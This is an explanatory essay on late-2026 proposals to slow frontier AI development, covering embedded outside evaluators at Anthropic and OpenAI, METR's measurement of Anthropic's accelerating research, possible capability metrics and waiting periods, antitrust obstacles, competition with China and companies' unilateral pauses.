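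On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four commitments: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside evaluator and a board committee that oversees all three. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord is not legally enforceable, and its commitments concern safeguards rather than the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

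On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass a certain level of capability until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed this into a company proposal on 30 November. They wanted limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and the industry could raise those limits as safeguards improved.

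A few hours earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would set safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further. The government could block unsafe models. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

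None of these plans yet meets all three conditions Anthropic set in June. Pachocki's comes closest on what should trigger and end a pause, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Hassabis's proposal doesn't specify the trigger, but it would fit fairly well with Pachocki's because its standards body could be the judge.

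### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's first step, admitting evaluators, is much less demanding than the other two. A company that does this gives up some secrecy but doesn't have to delay anything. The public learns something even if only one company does it. If several do, each can check whether the others are keeping their promises, which is why Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any slowdown. Admitting evaluators is therefore well suited to gradual uptake, unlike a long slowdown.

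Altman matched the pledge on evaluators the same day, whereas OpenAI had taken three months to follow Anthropic's first safety framework. Amodei attributes such imitation partly to recruitment. He asks new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. The Hugging Face attack and political pressure probably mattered more than recruitment in this case.

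Carrying out the promise took longer. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people from METR, the evaluation organisation, were working inside the company. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares two of these arrangements, drawing on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* for the first and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* for the second.

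| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto findings on risks, incidents or its practices | Two reports, which must state their limitations |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR may dispute them publicly | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

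METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest tier need approval to publish.

Critics say that OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that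 it expects to deepen the relationships.

The accord commits Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to an outside evaluator, but not to one who works inside the company with an employee's access. It also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

METR's presence at both Anthropic and OpenAI may prove useful, because an organisation that works inside two rivals can compare them without passing either one's secrets to the other. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR's work at OpenAI for now covers alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, so METR may not learn how fast OpenAI as a whole is progressing.

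### What full access could establish

METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic gives an idea of how well an outsider could verify a slowdown. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Anthropic says this project was separate from its embedded evaluators, but the access was similar.

Anthropic had previously estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR's estimate on the same index was 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still have believed that the underlying pace hadn't changed. A company could likewise appear to slow down by releasing fewer models while its research continued at full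 speed.

Even with this access, METR could not measure the speed-up precisely. It estimated a doubling but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If Anthropic promised to slow from twice its old pace to one and a half times, METR might be unable to tell whether it had done so, because both figures fall within that range. Employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence about the company as a whole.

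ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that disclosing them would show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern, but it would arise in any verified slowdown, since the best evidence of how fast a company is moving often reveals its methods.

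Rivals would therefore need to trust the evaluator. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and a rival might have more confidence in one that an independent body appointed.

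### What the companies would limit

Companies that wanted to slow down together would also have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI favours *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), alongside other tests. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of *p*, the surprise for that token is −log₂ *p* bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprise. For example, if a model gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the surprises are 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 4, which is the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens.

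Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their models' perplexity scores hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 750 bits. If the first model divides the passage into 250 tokens, its average surprise is 3 bits per token and its perplexity is 8. If the second divides it into 200 longer tokens, its average is 3.75 bits and its perplexity is about 13.5. Measuring surprise per character would correct for this, but the companies would also have to use the same test passages and keep them out of the training data.

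Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models more capable by improving how they reason. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has published its models' progress on the measure, but that outsiders can't check the figures because they come from the company's internal code.

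In 2023, OpenAI suggested tracking computing power, which is easier to observe than capability. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent speed-up at Anthropic. A rule that limited computing power to its earlier growth rate would therefore not have prevented the speed-up.

METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research, though this estimate is very uncertain. If it is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help, instead of twice. Amodei's proposed waiting period directly targets AI's help with research. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days before letting each new model that advances the frontier help with research on future models, except for safety work.

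METR's report also gives a rough idea of how much difference a longer wait would make. Anthropic finished training one internal model in July, a second in August or September, and a third in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Under a 14-day rule, the July model could have helped with most of the work on the second. Under a 90-day rule, it could not have helped until October, when the second model was finished and the third was finished or nearly finished.

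An evaluator with access to computer logs could check a waiting period more easily than a company's rate of progress. As with oil tankers, a specific requirement is easier to verify than a result. The exemption for safety work would probably be the weak point, since research that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too.

### The antitrust problem

American law may prevent rival AI companies from agreeing to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat some kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification, and a classic example is an agreement to limit output. A court could easily see a joint promise to delay new models as an agreement of this kind.

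Felstead argues that the risk depends on how companies design the pause. The first three rows of the table show versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, and the last shows Felstead's preferred solution.

| Arrangement | Who decides when a company pauses | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The company itself, under public pressure | Low |
| Mutual auditor | An auditor that has a separate contract with each company | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
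| Pausing agreement | All the companies, under joint terms | High |
| Legal duty to pause | Congress, by setting thresholds in law | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

An agreement to pause needs firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties to work. These features would also help a plaintiff prove that competitors had made an illegal agreement. Conditional commitments, which economic theory recommends for free-rider problems, are therefore among the legally riskiest arrangements.

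Companies could try to defend a pause on safety grounds, but the precedent is discouraging. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous construction. It held that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with the companies. A court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test.

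Some kinds of cooperation carry much less legal risk. The law firm Holland & Knight says a court would look very differently at companies that jointly fund safety research but set their own timetables. Embedded evaluators need no agreement between competitors. But existing laws that protect joint research cover only part of what a slowdown would involve, so the firm recommends talking to the government and perhaps seeking a new exemption. Amodei also says some forms of coordination would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver.

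Fear of an antitrust lawsuit may be enough to stop companies from trying to slow down together. A company that loses can owe three times the damage it caused, and even a company that wins may spend years in court. Clearer guidance from federal agencies would help, and the agencies have opened an inquiry into rules for cooperation between competitors. But a promise by federal officials not to sue would not bind state attorneys general.

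It is hard to tell how much of the companies' hesitation comes from antitrust law. Admitting evaluators carries little antitrust risk, yet they have done considerably less of it than they could have. An exemption would permit a slowdown but would not remove the incentive to race while others hold back.

### Losing ground to China

Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. By his own figures, this is longer than the American lead over China, so China could catch up before the extra time ran out.

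His reply is to slow China by other means. He wants the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect its models from theft, and prevent unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one. These measures could widen the American lead. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American advances, they would also slow down whenever American companies did. Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that China's ability to follow closely doesn't mean it could advance the frontier as quickly by itself.

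It is unclear whether the same policy could bring China into an agreement. The ozone treaty's trade ban put pressure on outsiders because they could escape the ban by joining. Amodei wants to keep export controls in place while pursuing cooperation on safety, which gives China less reason to accept limits of its own. Senator Bernie Sanders instead called for the American and Chinese presidents to negotiate a treaty that pauses advanced AI development, according to The Tribune's *Direction is correct*. Such a treaty would remove the problem of the lead, but both governments would need a way to verify compliance.

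### Protecting the leading companies

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for frontier developers would let established companies write regulations that only they could afford to follow. He also objects that Amodei's plan depends on officials with the power to stop AI development but includes little about who would control them.

Applying the rules only to the most advanced models, as OpenAI recommended in 2023, would spare most small companies. The effect on close competitors depends on what the rules limit. A capability level that nobody may pass without better safeguards lets rivals catch up while the leader waits, whereas a limit on everyone's yearly progress keeps the leader ahead. OpenAI suggested limiting yearly progress in 2023 but recently proposed a capability limit, which should be easier for smaller developers to accept.

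Amodei answers the concern about control partly by opposing a federal monopoly on regulation. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. These measures would guard against a lenient federal regulator, but not against one that is too strict or favours particular companies.

### Acting without waiting for rivals

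Many critics think the companies' proposals require too little. In September, Congressman Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough*. Others ask why companies that consider their own pace dangerous don't simply slow down. That question is harder to avoid because METR found that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as before, at a time when its chief executive was calling for restraint.

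Anthropic argued in June that stopping alone would change who leads without giving society a way to decide what should happen next. That is a good argument against a long pause but a weaker one against a short pause. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since held back without a matching promise from their rivals.

OpenAI says its September pause in training and testing put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it now cites this as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has also paused new frontier releases until it is better at detecting misuse.

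If Anthropic has a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. Anthropic now makes about as much research progress in six weeks as it did in 12 before the speed-up, so the same delay loses twice as much progress. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day waiting period on itself but wants the law to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone, which may show how long Amodei thinks a company can wait on its own.

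Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by January. Apollo's four-month assessment of OpenAI is unlikely to be finished by then, so Anthropic will probably have to decide without knowing much about how carefully its closest rival is proceeding.
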